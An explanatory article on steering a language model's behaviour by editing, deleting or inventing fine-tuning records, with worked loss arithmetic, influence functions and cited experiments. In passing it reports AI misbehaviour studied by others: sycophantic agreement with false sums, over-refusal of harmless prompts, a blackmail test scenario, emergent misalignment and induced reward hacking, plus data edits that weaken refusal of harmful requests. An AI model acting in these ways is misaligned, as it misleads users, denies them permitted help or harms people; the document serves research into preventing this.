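# Changing a language model's behaviour by editing or adding fine-tuning records

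## Fine-tuning records and what it means to intervene through them

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer takes a base model, which is a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, called records. Most records pair a prompt with the response the model should give. Developers use supervised fine-tuning to make models follow instructions, answer questions or write in a particular style. It is often the first step in aligning a model, before reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

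The records shape what the model learns at this stage, so a developer who wants different behaviour can rewrite some responses, delete some records, or add records of conversations that never took place, and then train again.

### How a record acts on the model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_T) to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as in the notation of *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026):

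p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Training reduces a single number, the loss. For a record with prompt x and response y, the loss is −log p(y | x), which is zero when the model gives the response a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. The average over the dataset is the cross-entropy loss. Usually only the response tokens count towards the loss, so the model uses the prompt as context but isn't trained to produce it.

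The model gives every token a score, called the logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) give the slope of the loss at a single position with respect to the score of token k as p_k − Q_k, where p_k is the model's probability for that token and Q_k is 1 for the recorded token and 0 for every other. If the recorded token has a probability of 0.3, the slope for its score is −0.7, so a gradient descent step raises that score in proportion to 0.7. The same step lowers the score of a rival token with a probability of 0.5 in proportion to 0.5. These changes shrink towards zero as the recorded token's probability approaches 1.

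This calculation does not depend on whether the response is true or whether anyone ever wrote it sincerely. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental toolkit that relies on this fact. The toolkit fine-tunes small models on one fixed, false answer for each of the 81 additions of two single-digit numbers, using the same loss as for the correct sums.

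Fine-tuning can adjust all the weights of the base model, or it can freeze them and train a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Both methods use the same records and the same loss. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 LoRA for it has about 131,000. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, used rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention layers of 12 models.

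### An assistant that should admit when nobody knows

For example, a developer might fine-tune an assistant on 10,000 records and find that it answers ordinary questions well but tends to make up an answer when a question has no known one. The developer wants it to say that the answer is not known, which is the target behaviour. The table shows one record before and after an edit, and one invented record, for which the developer wrote both the prompt and the response.

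| Record | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Where is the tomb of Alexander the Great? | It lies beneath the Nabi Daniel Mosque in Alexandria. |
| Edited | Where is the tomb of Alexander the Great? | Nobody knows. Ancient writers place it in Alexandria, but archaeologists have not found it. |
| Invented | What language did the builders of Stonehenge speak? | That is not known. They left no writing, and no other evidence of their language survives. |

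Both changed records show the wanted behaviour. An invented record can also be a synthetic document, such as an article that describes the assistant as candid about open questions but doesn't show it answering one.

A target behaviour has to be measured. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies nearly the same behaviour under the name "abstention" and mainly uses recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines to answer. A model that declines every question gets 100% recall, so the tests in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) mix answerable and unanswerable questions in equal numbers and also measure precision, the share of refusals that are on unanswerable questions.

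*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a way to teach a model to decline questions through its fine-tuning records. The method finds questions that the model gets wrong, then makes "I don't know" or a similar phrase the response in their records. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reused it. In the *R-Tuning* experiments, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters declined 96.62% of a set of questions with false premises after this training, compared with 18.35% after ordinary fine-tuning, even with a prompt that allowed it to decline. The developer here cares about what nobody knows, rather than what the model doesn't know, but the edit takes the same form.

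A dataset of 10,000 records is ordinary for such work. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) used 9,000 simulated question–answer pairs to give models a conversational tone, and with suitable settings 100 of them were enough for more than 90% of responses to have it. But a tone applies to every response, while the assistant has to learn a behaviour that applies to only some questions. That is probably harder, so 100 records should not be assumed to be enough.

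### From D to D′

Let θ₀ stand for the weights of the base model, D for the dataset, and s for the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training such as the order of the records and the starting values of an adapter. Fine-tuning is then a function F that returns the fitted weights:

θ = F(θ₀, D, s)

F takes in the rest of the recipe: the loss, the size of the steps, the number of records per step, the number of passes over the data. A data intervention replaces D with another dataset D′ and keeps everything else as it was:

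θ′ = F(θ₀, D′, s)

Running F again in this way is called a refit. If B is a measure of behaviour, such as recall on unanswerable questions, the effect of the intervention is B(θ′) − B(θ), where θ′ and θ are both fine-tuned models. Comparing θ′ with the base model θ₀ instead would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the other records. Luo and colleagues, for example, cite earlier findings that fine-tuning can by itself reduce a model's readiness to abstain.

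Their experiments follow the definition closely. They changed 1,600 of 64,000 records, or 2.5%. They chose these records using influence functions, which estimate how behaviour would shift if one record counted slightly more or less. They deleted the chosen records, doubled their weight in the loss, or rewrote their responses while keeping the prompts. Every run used the same base model, settings and record order, so that a change in order could not be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

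Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, interpret the same design causally. They study pretraining, the earlier stage of training on a large corpus, but say a similar method would suit other stages. They modify a batch of documents, restart training from the checkpoint just before that batch with the saved optimizer state, and compare the resulting model with the original. They count a measurable difference as a causal effect of the property they changed, even if the behaviour has other causes or does not disappear.

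It is easiest to keep everything else the same when the edit rewrites responses, because each record keeps its place in the order. Adding or deleting records changes the length of the run. At 100 records per step, one pass over 10,000 records takes 100 steps, and one pass over 10,500 takes 105. Some of the measured difference may then come from the extra training rather than from the new records' content. A control dataset helps to separate the two effects. Marques and colleagues pair each dataset that teaches an arithmetic rule with one that has the same range of answers but follows no rule, and compare the results.

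### Repeated prompts and recorded frequencies

In one simple case it is possible to work out exactly what the loss favours. Suppose ten of the 10,000 records have the same prompt, the question about Alexander's tomb. Eight give the mosque in identical words, and two give the "nobody knows" response, also in identical words. Let q be the probability that the model assigns to the mosque response. Probability spent on any third response only raises the loss, so at the minimum the other response has probability 1 − q. The average loss over the ten records is

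L(q) = −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

The derivative of the loss is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.8. The model with the lowest loss therefore gives the mosque 80% of the time and admits ignorance 20% of the time, as the records do. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.50 at q = 0.8, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.93 at q = 0.99. A model that is nearly certain of the majority response does worse than one that gives each response a probability of 0.5, because its loss on the two minority records is very high.

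The slopes from Xie and colleagues also show this balance, if each response is treated as a single token. At q = 0.8, each of the eight mosque records pushes the mosque's score up by 0.2, and each of the other two pushes it down by 0.8. The pushes in each direction total 1.6, so they cancel and the model stays where it is.

The same holds for any number of different responses. Write p̂(y) for the share of the records for a prompt that contain response y, and q(y) for the model's probability of it. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, uses the standard identity

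−Σ p̂(y) log q(y) = H(p̂) + KL(p̂ ‖ q)

H, the entropy, depends only on the records, so training cannot reduce it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when q(y) = p̂(y) for every response. So **for a repeated prompt, cross-entropy is lowest when the probability of each response equals its frequency among the responses recorded for that prompt**. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) states the minimum in the same terms. The result also holds for responses of many tokens, because matching the recorded frequency of each next token, given the tokens before it, matches the frequency of the complete responses.

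The developer can therefore calculate in advance how far an edit moves the optimum. Deleting four of the eight mosque records leaves four, against two that say "nobody knows", and raises the optimal probability of "nobody knows" from 20% to 33%. Rewriting the same four to say "nobody knows" leaves four against six and raises it to 60%. The model's responses also depend on how the developer draws them from these probabilities. Software that always picks the most probable token would still give the mosque every time after the deletion, but never after the rewrite.

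The result has a narrow scope. Most prompts in a real dataset occur once, and for them the optimum is a probability of 1 on the recorded response. The formula does not apply to prompts that occur in no record. How the assistant answers a new question, such as where Genghis Khan is buried, depends on how the network generalises, which can only be determined by experiment.

Even for repeated prompts, real training gets close to the optimum but doesn't reach it. Softmax never returns a probability of exactly zero, so, as Thrampoulidis points out, a model with finite weights always keeps a little probability on tokens that never occur in the records, and its loss stays above H. In practice, two other reasons matter more. Training stops after a few passes, and all prompts share the same weights, so a step that improves one response can worsen another.

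Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to reproduce the shares of opinion survey respondents who chose each answer. Jo scored the model by a distance that grows with how much probability it misplaces and how far along the answer scale it misplaces it. Fine-tuning reduced the mean distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the questions used in training and to 0.13 on new ones. Even on questions whose correct shares it had seen in training, the model still missed by about half the original distance. The model is small, and a larger one might come closer.

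Baldelli and colleagues tested models of up to 27 billion parameters in a setting closer to ordinary records. They asked the models for random numbers from a stated distribution. One of their two methods trained the models on single numbers drawn from that distribution, with 16 fresh draws per prompt in each pass. The sampling error fell by a median factor of two to four. They measured this on distributions and parameter settings outside the training data, so the remaining error includes failures to generalise as well as failures to fit. An 8 to 2 split in the assistant's records is best read as a target near 80%, and the actual rate has to be measured.

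### Other ways to change behaviour

A data intervention changes the records before training and affects the weights only when the model is fine-tuned on the changed records. Prompting and activation steering leave the weights unchanged. Prompting changes the text the model receives with a request, while activation steering changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it answers. Direct weight editing changes the weights after training by a targeted calculation, without another run over the dataset.

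Wong (2022), in a set of course notes titled *Interventions*, classifies these methods slightly differently. He counts rebalancing a dataset as a data intervention but groups fine-tuning on corrected examples with model interventions such as weight editing. His three requirements for a fix are useful under either classification: the model should give the right output on the corrected input, give it on similar inputs too, and not change on distant ones. He warns that fine-tuning on the corrections alone tends to overfit and fail the second and third requirements, and says that training on the original data as well fixes the third but takes more compute. A refit on D′ includes this original data, because D′ still contains the thousands of records the developer left untouched.

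The assistant's developer now has four questions. What should the edited and invented records contain? How exact is the result, and in what sense? What resources does a refit take, given that every further change to the records requires another? Can a single fitted model treat requests differently, for instance by telling one group of users "nobody knows" and giving another a best guess?

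## Editing records that are already in the dataset

A developer can do three things to a record that is already in the dataset: delete it, change how much it counts, or rewrite its response. (An edit can also alter the prompt, which changes when the model shows a behaviour rather than what the behaviour is.) A weighted version of the loss makes the three easy to compare. Each record i has a weight w_i, normally 1, and a loss ℓ:

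L(θ) = Σ w_i × ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ)

The table applies each operation to the record in which the assistant places Alexander's tomb beneath the Nabi Daniel Mosque.

| Operation | Change to the loss | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | w = 0 | 9,999 records remain, and the mosque response no longer counts |
| Reweighting | w = α, for example 2 or 0.5 | The mosque response counts twice, or half as much |
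| Rewriting | w = 1, new response | The response becomes "Nobody knows", with a short explanation |

Deleting a record is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Neither deletion nor any other reweighting can add a response that the dataset lacks. If none of the 10,000 records contains an admission of ignorance, the developer can delete every made-up answer and still have no record that favours "nobody knows". Whether the refitted assistant then admits ignorance depends on the remaining records and on the base model's existing tendencies.

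### Estimating what one record contributes

With 10,000 records, the developer needs a way to choose which ones to edit. They could read them all, or refit the model once without each record and see what changes, but the second method would take 10,000 refits. Influence functions, which statisticians developed long before language models, estimate the effect of removing each record without refitting the model.

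The method starts by adding a little extra weight ε to one record z_i = (x_i, y_i). As Luo and colleagues write it, the weights that minimise the loss then depend on ε:

θ(ε) = argmin [ J(θ) + ε ℓ(z_i, θ) ], where J(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(z_j, θ)

N is the number of records and J is their average loss. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z_i, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H × dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z_i, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_i, θ). The last step is the chain rule. If f(θ) is a smooth measure of behaviour, the influence of the record on it is

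I_f(z_i) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_i, θ)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z_i, θ) lists how the record's loss changes with each of the model's weights, and ∇f(θ) lists the same for the behaviour. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves. Its inverse converts the record's gradient into a movement of the minimum, which is smaller in directions where the loss curves more sharply. The superscript ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added. A positive result predicts that giving the record more weight would increase f, and a negative result predicts a decrease.

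Recall cannot serve as f because it counts yes-or-no outcomes and so has no useful gradient. As a proxy, Luo and colleagues used the model's average log-probability per token for short abstaining responses to 300 held-out questions.

The Hessian is the hardest part to compute. A layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs has about 4.2 million weights, so its block of the Hessian alone would have nearly 18 trillion entries. Luo and colleagues approximated this block with EK-FAC, which uses two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature in each direction using the gradients of the actual records.

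### From a tiny change of weight to a large edit

The ten records about Alexander's tomb, eight with the mosque and two with "nobody knows", are simple enough to check the formula by hand. Let r be the probability of "nobody knows", which is 0.2 at the optimum, and let the model have one weight, the score of that response minus the score of the mosque. A mosque record then has a gradient of r = 0.2. The average loss has a second derivative of r(1 − r) = 0.16, and so, by coincidence of the algebra, does r have a slope of 0.16. The influence of one mosque record on r is

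−0.16 × (1/0.16) × 0.2 = −0.2

Deleting the record means setting ε to −1/10, so the formula predicts that r will rise by 0.02, to 22%. The exact answer is 2/9, which is also about 22%. For larger deletions, the formula underestimates the rise.

| Mosque records changed | Deletion, estimated | Deletion, exact | Rewriting, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| 4 | 28% | 33% | 60% |
| 8 | 36% | 100% | 100% |

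The formula is a linear approximation to the true curve at ε = 0, so it becomes less accurate as the curve bends away from the line. The table also gives a reason to expect rewriting a record to have more effect than deleting it. If the wanted response makes up a share r of n records, deleting one unwanted response raises that share by about r/n, because the total shrinks while the number of wanted responses stays the same. Rewriting the unwanted response as the wanted one raises the share by 1/n, whatever r is. When r is 1%, rewriting one record raises the share about 100 times as much as deleting one.

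The method is harder to apply to large networks than to a model with one weight. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind it. One is that the Hessian can be inverted reliably. Inverting it involves dividing by its eigenvalues, which measure curvature in different directions, and most of them are so close to zero that the division magnifies errors. Developers usually add a small constant to keep the division stable, but in one of their image models that constant was about 0.0001, too small to offset the most negative eigenvalue of about −5. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse. Their estimator samples many slightly different versions of the model and measures whether a record's loss and the target loss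 rise and fall together.

Schioppa and colleagues showed that most of the five problems can be repaired, but not the last. Training takes thousands of steps, and each starts from the weights the previous one produced. A small change in the loss shifts the first steps slightly, and later steps can enlarge the shift until the straight-line estimate no longer holds. In their tests on BERT (a language model) and ResNet (an image model), predictions became less accurate as training went on, even with all randomness fixed. They concluded that influence functions predict the effect of a few further training steps rather than a full refit. The assistant's developer plans to refit from the base model, so the predicted values are unreliable, though the ranking may still be usable.

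The formula describes rewriting even less well. The mosque record's influence score depends on the gradient of its response. Rewriting the response changes that gradient, so the old score contains no information about the new one. Luo and colleagues therefore use the scores only to choose which records to rewrite, not to predict the effect of rewriting them.

*Under the Influence* (2026) tested the ranking on training data where the target property could be verified. High-scoring records were relevant on average, but some did not have the property themselves. A record can score highly because it shares some other feature with the test questions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies redundancy as another cause of poor rankings. Redundancy also matters for editing, because removing one of 50 records that teach the same thing changes little.

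### The same 1,600 records, deleted, doubled or rewritten

Earlier studies had found that deleting or upweighting high-influence records often worked no better than doing the same to random ones. This could be because influence functions are a poor way to select records, or because changing records' weights is a poor way to use even a good selection. Luo and colleagues separated the two explanations by applying every operation to the same selected records.

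The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on part of a public instruction dataset, in one pass of 500 steps. For each model, they ranked all 64,000 records by influence on abstention and selected the top 1,600 and the bottom 1,600. The formula predicts that giving the top records more weight would increase abstention. One of these contains a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. Giving the bottom records more weight is predicted to reduce abstention. One of them pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a confident answer.

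The experimenters rewrote the records by replacing each response with one of 80 stock phrases that decline to answer. They also rewrote responses in the other direction, towards answering. As a control, they applied the same operations to random sets of 1,600 records. The table gives recall, in percent, after rewriting towards abstention.

| Model | No edit | Random records rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
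|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting records from the better end of the ranking added 10 to 16 points over rewriting random records. Random rewriting did little, so the stock phrases have to be attached to suitable prompts to have much effect. Rewriting selected records towards answering lowered recall, again by more than the same edit to random records.

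Deleting or doubling the same records produced small, unstable changes that did not reliably improve on the unedited run, and some went in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues tried other weights and found no consistent relation between weight and effect. They also tried editing 800, 1,600 and 3,200 records. Rewriting more records generally had a larger effect, but deleting or upweighting more records sometimes moved abstention further in the wrong direction.

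Rewriting records at either end of the ranking worked well, although the formula predicts opposite effects for them. On three of the four models, the bottom-ranked records gave the larger final gain. This makes sense if the ranking finds records related to unanswerable questions, whether their current responses answer or decline. The response in a bottom-ranked record often answers a question it should decline, so rewriting it changes more. Luo and colleagues tested this by selecting records whose internal representation in the model most resembled that of an unanswerable question. Rewriting those responses towards abstention helped much less, probably because many of them already declined.

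Another check kept the model fixed and recalculated each record's influence using its new response. The influence of the bottom-ranked records changed from negative to positive. Bayesian influence functions, the estimator from Kreer and colleagues, gave the rewritten responses higher scores than the originals throughout training. The new responses therefore push the weights towards abstention, at least near the unedited model's weights.

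Recall alone overstates the gain. When bottom-ranked records were rewritten for OLMo2-7B, precision fell from 77.0% to 67.7%, and accuracy, the share of all questions that the model correctly answered or declined, stayed at about 70%. Because unanswerable questions made up a little under half of the test, this means the model newly declined about as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones. Accuracy also changed by less than one point on the other three models when the rewritten records came from the end of the ranking that gave higher recall. Luo and colleagues call the penalty minor, and it is by the measure they emphasise, F1, which combines recall and precision. F1 improved in every case. The penalty may matter more to a developer who wants an assistant that still answers ordinary questions.

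The gains were largest for questions with no known answer and questions with false premises, the two kinds that the experimenters had used to compute influence. For questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting the selected records did not consistently beat rewriting randomly chosen ones, so the models had not learned a general habit of declining. The smallest model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 38.7% to 36.2%, but rewriting randomly chosen records caused a similar fall, so the choice of records was not the cause.

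The stock phrases may account for part of the lost precision, because they contain nothing specific to the question. The edited record about Alexander's tomb includes what is known about the tomb. Responses like that one might help a model tell open questions from settled ones, but the experiment did not include any.

Luo and colleagues used OLMo2-1B's ranking to choose records for the three larger models. The effects were sometimes above and sometimes below those from each model's own ranking, but they generally differed substantially from those of random selection. The two OLMo2 models shared 41.5% of their top-ranked records and 49.5% of their bottom-ranked ones.

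In *Infusion* (2026), Rosser, Kirk and colleagues used influence estimates to make much smaller edits to training documents. They describe their language experiments as preliminary, and as most successful at amplifying behaviours that a model had already learned. Luo and colleagues add that *Infusion* reliably changed behaviour only in image models and that its effects on language models shrank with longer training.

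### Refusal of harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with a different target behaviour, refusal of harmful requests. The table shows their scores for the top-ranked records on three of the ten benchmarks. HarmBench tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, and WJB-Harmful does the same with requests disguised to get past the model's training. XSTest tests whether the model needlessly refuses harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Higher scores are better on all three.

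| Edit | WJB-Harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten towards refusal | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten towards refusal, random records | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten away from refusal | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |

Rewriting towards refusal raised the score on disguised harmful requests from 0.792 to 0.880, but it halved the XSTest score, from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting the bottom-ranked records changed both scores less, to 0.831 and 0.368. Luo and colleagues interpret the fall on XSTest as over-refusal and suspect that their 300 example requests covered too broad a range. Their interpretation is plausible, but XSTest also fell to 0.252 when the records were rewritten away from refusal. Over-refusal cannot explain that fall, so the score must also reflect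 some other kind of error.

Rewriting records towards refusal raised the WJB-Harmful score by 0.088, while rewriting them away from refusal lowered it by 0.458. The unedited model already refused most of these requests, which left little room for improvement. Rewriting random records away from refusal lowered the score almost as far, to 0.346, so the ranking added almost nothing on this benchmark. Deleting records or doubling their weight left the score between 0.763 and 0.793, whether the records came from the top of the ranking, the bottom or a random draw.

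### Deleting the records that show an unwanted trait

The obvious way to remove an unwanted behaviour from a model is to delete the fine-tuning records that show it and retrain. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee, working with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tested this on seven behaviours: bold formatting, "both sides" framing, references to ethical frameworks, politically liberal answers, answers friendly to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user.

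Their base model was OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 records, a 1% sample of the original fine-tuning dataset, and measured each behaviour with 100 questions that another language model scored. They then ranked the records in four ways:

- EK-FAC influence scores.
- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier on the model's activations.
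- A comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning.
- A language model that read each record and judged how far it might encourage the behaviour.

For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25% of records and trained a new adapter on the rest. For the control runs, they removed the same number of records at random.

For six of the seven behaviours, removing the chosen records was generally no better than removing random ones. The most striking case was the model's habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing 10% of the dataset did not make the phrase any less common in the model's answers, even though only about 0.2% of the records contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". One run appeared to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that model had failed to learn to act as an assistant and scored like the base model on everything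 else.

Refusal was the exception, because removing the records that the probe or the judge ranked highest did reduce it. When Rosser and Lee added such records to a dataset of coding problems, refusal returned.

The methods for finding records worked at least to some extent. Rosser and Lee tested them on a mixture of 6,000 harmless conversations and 6,000 records of risky financial advice, which were the known source of trouble. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns bad behaviour in one narrow area starts to behave badly in others. In each test, they removed 6,000 records.

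| Choice of the 6,000 removed records | Risky-advice records removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

Deletion worked here, and the judge found 97.3% of the bad records. The influence scores did only slightly better than chance at reducing misalignment, even though they found more bad records than the activation comparison did. A developer who wants to delete records with an obvious fault may do better with a language model that reads them than with influence functions.

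Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the six persistent behaviours. Fine-tuning may teach them through weak signals spread across the whole dataset, with no small set of records responsible. Or the base model may already have learned them as parts of an assistant-like character, which fine-tuning on almost any suitable data brings out. They lean towards the second explanation. Mid-training had included 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning, some of it from a dataset that the fine-tuning data reused. When they trained the base model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, most of the behaviours still appeared, though bold formatting and the remark about feelings were weaker and refusal did not increase. Just starting the base model's reasoning with the word "Okay" also moved its answers towards those of the fine-tuned model.

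If mid-training supplied the behaviours, deletion should work better on a model without it. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated the removal for two behaviours, "both sides" framing and the remark about feelings, starting from OLMo 3 after pretraining alone. This model needed four times as much training before it acted as a coherent assistant. Deletion then worked somewhat better, especially for the remark about feelings when they removed 10% of the records, but still less well than they had expected for such a rare phrase. Models that showed less of a behaviour also tended to be worse assistants in general, so part of the improvement is hard to interpret. The rerun gives their preferred explanation some support but does not confirm it.

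### Why deletion is weak where rewriting is strong

The most likely reason is that deleting a record removes one source of the unwanted behaviour while other records or the base model still supply it, whereas rewriting the record adds a signal against the behaviour. The arithmetic of the ten records supports this, since deletion only increases the share of the records that remain. That doesn't help if those records and the base model all favour the unwanted behaviour.

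The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that swapped or dropped responses to the same prompts. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned a Gemini 3 Flash base model on responses to 10,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was really 2026 when a larger Gemini model had written the responses, but not when other companies' models had written them.

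For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using the other companies' responses for only those prompts, and Gemini's for the other 9,266, removed the date confusion. Dropping the 734 prompts entirely had almost no effect. The team found a similar pattern in a contrived test where the model could resort to blackmail, though there the prompts that mattered were 540 involving role-play. Nearly every other change they tried also affected blackmail, so date confusion is the clearer example.

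Google DeepMind describes the failure of deletion as a leak, in which related behaviour replaces the clearest examples after they are removed. The remaining records may contain milder forms of the trait that no filter catches. They may also be consistent with a character that has the trait, so the model infers it. Or the dataset may not settle whether the model should have the trait, in which case the model falls back on its pretraining. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* describes how to reproduce such effects on open models, which should make it easier for others to try to tell them apart.

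The swap also differs from the deletion in more than its contrary signal, because responses from another company's model differ from Gemini's in length, tone, reasoning and much else, any of which might matter. Luo and colleagues used stock phrases, which give a purer signal, but they changed 2.5% of the records, while Rosser and Lee removed 10% or 25%. This may be why deletion reduced refusal in Rosser and Lee's study but hardly changed it in Luo and colleagues', where many other records that teach refusal were probably still in the dataset. The two groups also used different base models and fine-tuning data.

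The account is also incomplete for the behaviours it does cover. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model the remark about feelings. When Rosser and Lee cut off answers just before the remark and let both models continue, the fine-tuned model behaved differently from the base model, as it did for refusal. Yet deleting records reduced refusal and left the remark in place.

Rosser and Lee tried rewriting records for only one stubborn behaviour, bold formatting. They removed the bold markers from the training records and retrained the model, which then used bold in as many answers as before. If the edit had made every record plain, this result would be strong evidence against the idea that a contrary signal is enough. But a commenter on the post, who understood the edit to have covered only the coding records, reported a quick replication in which removing bold from the right records did help.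 The commenter had Claude run the replication and warned that it might be wrong in subtle ways. The replication also had a different starting point. In the post, fine-tuning raised bold use from 29% to 96%, but the replication found 69% before any fine-tuning, possibly because the questions were different. A base model that already uses bold in most answers would be a strong source of the habit, and editing only some of the records would leave the habit largely intact.

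## Adding invented records

Rewriting can only correct responses to prompts that the dataset already contains. If 12 of the assistant's 10,000 records have prompts about something nobody knows, the developer can rewrite only those 12 responses. Invented records remove this limit, because the developer writes both the prompt and the response, or writes a text that has no prompt.

There are two kinds of invented record. A demonstration shows the assistant doing what the developer wants, while a synthetic document only describes a fact or the assistant's behaviour. The table gives an example of each.

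| Kind | Prompt | Text to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | What happened to the crew of the Mary Celeste? | Nobody knows. Another ship found her adrift in the Atlantic in December 1872 with no one aboard, and no trace of the crew ever turned up. |
| Synthetic document | None | Teachers who have tried the assistant in history lessons mention one habit above all. When a pupil asks about something historians have never settled, it tells them so, and then explains what evidence there is. |

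The synthetic document has no prompt, so all of its text counts towards the loss, and training makes the model more likely to produce an article about teachers. The article can only affect how the assistant answers pupils if the model connects a description of the assistant with its own responses. Hu, Wright and colleagues study this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* as a form of out-of-context reasoning, in which information from training documents changes a model's behaviour even though nothing in the prompt refers to it.

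### Teaching a model to disregard the user's opinion

An early and clear example of invented demonstrations concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer a user seems to want even when it is wrong. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, studied it in Flan-PaLM, a family of instruction-tuned Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters. They wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked the models whether they agreed. All but the smallest model disagreed almost every time. But when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

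The remedy needed claims known to be true or false. Wei and colleagues made them from 17 public text classification datasets, in which each input already has a label. If a dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, the claim that the sentence is positive is true and the claim that it is not positive is false.

The next step was to invent a user for each prompt from a fixed template, which supplied a name, an age, a university post and a doctorate in linguistics. The prompt then stated that the user agreed or disagreed with the claim, and ended by asking the model for its own view. The target response was always the correct one, whatever the user had said.

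| Claim | User's opinion | Response to learn |
|---|---|---|
| True | Agrees | Agree |
| True | Disagrees | Agree |
| False | Agrees | Disagree |
| False | Disagrees | Disagree |

If the four combinations are equally common, the user's opinion matches the correct response half the time, so deferring to the user increases the loss. A model that follows the user with a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.20, compared with 0.69 for one that guesses. A model that gives the correct response a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, but to do this it must distinguish true claims from false ones.

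If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, training it on records about that claim teaches it to guess. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues asked each model about the claims in 100,000 examples, without the users' opinions. They dropped the examples that a model answered wrongly from its training set, so each model trained on a different subset. They then mixed five parts of the invented data with one part of ordinary instruction data and trained each model for 1,000 steps. Training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

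After the training, every model except the smallest rejected almost all the false sums, whether or not the user agreed with them, although the training data contained no mathematics. The effect was smaller on questions of opinion, such as political ones, where the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. Scores on two general benchmarks did not fall.

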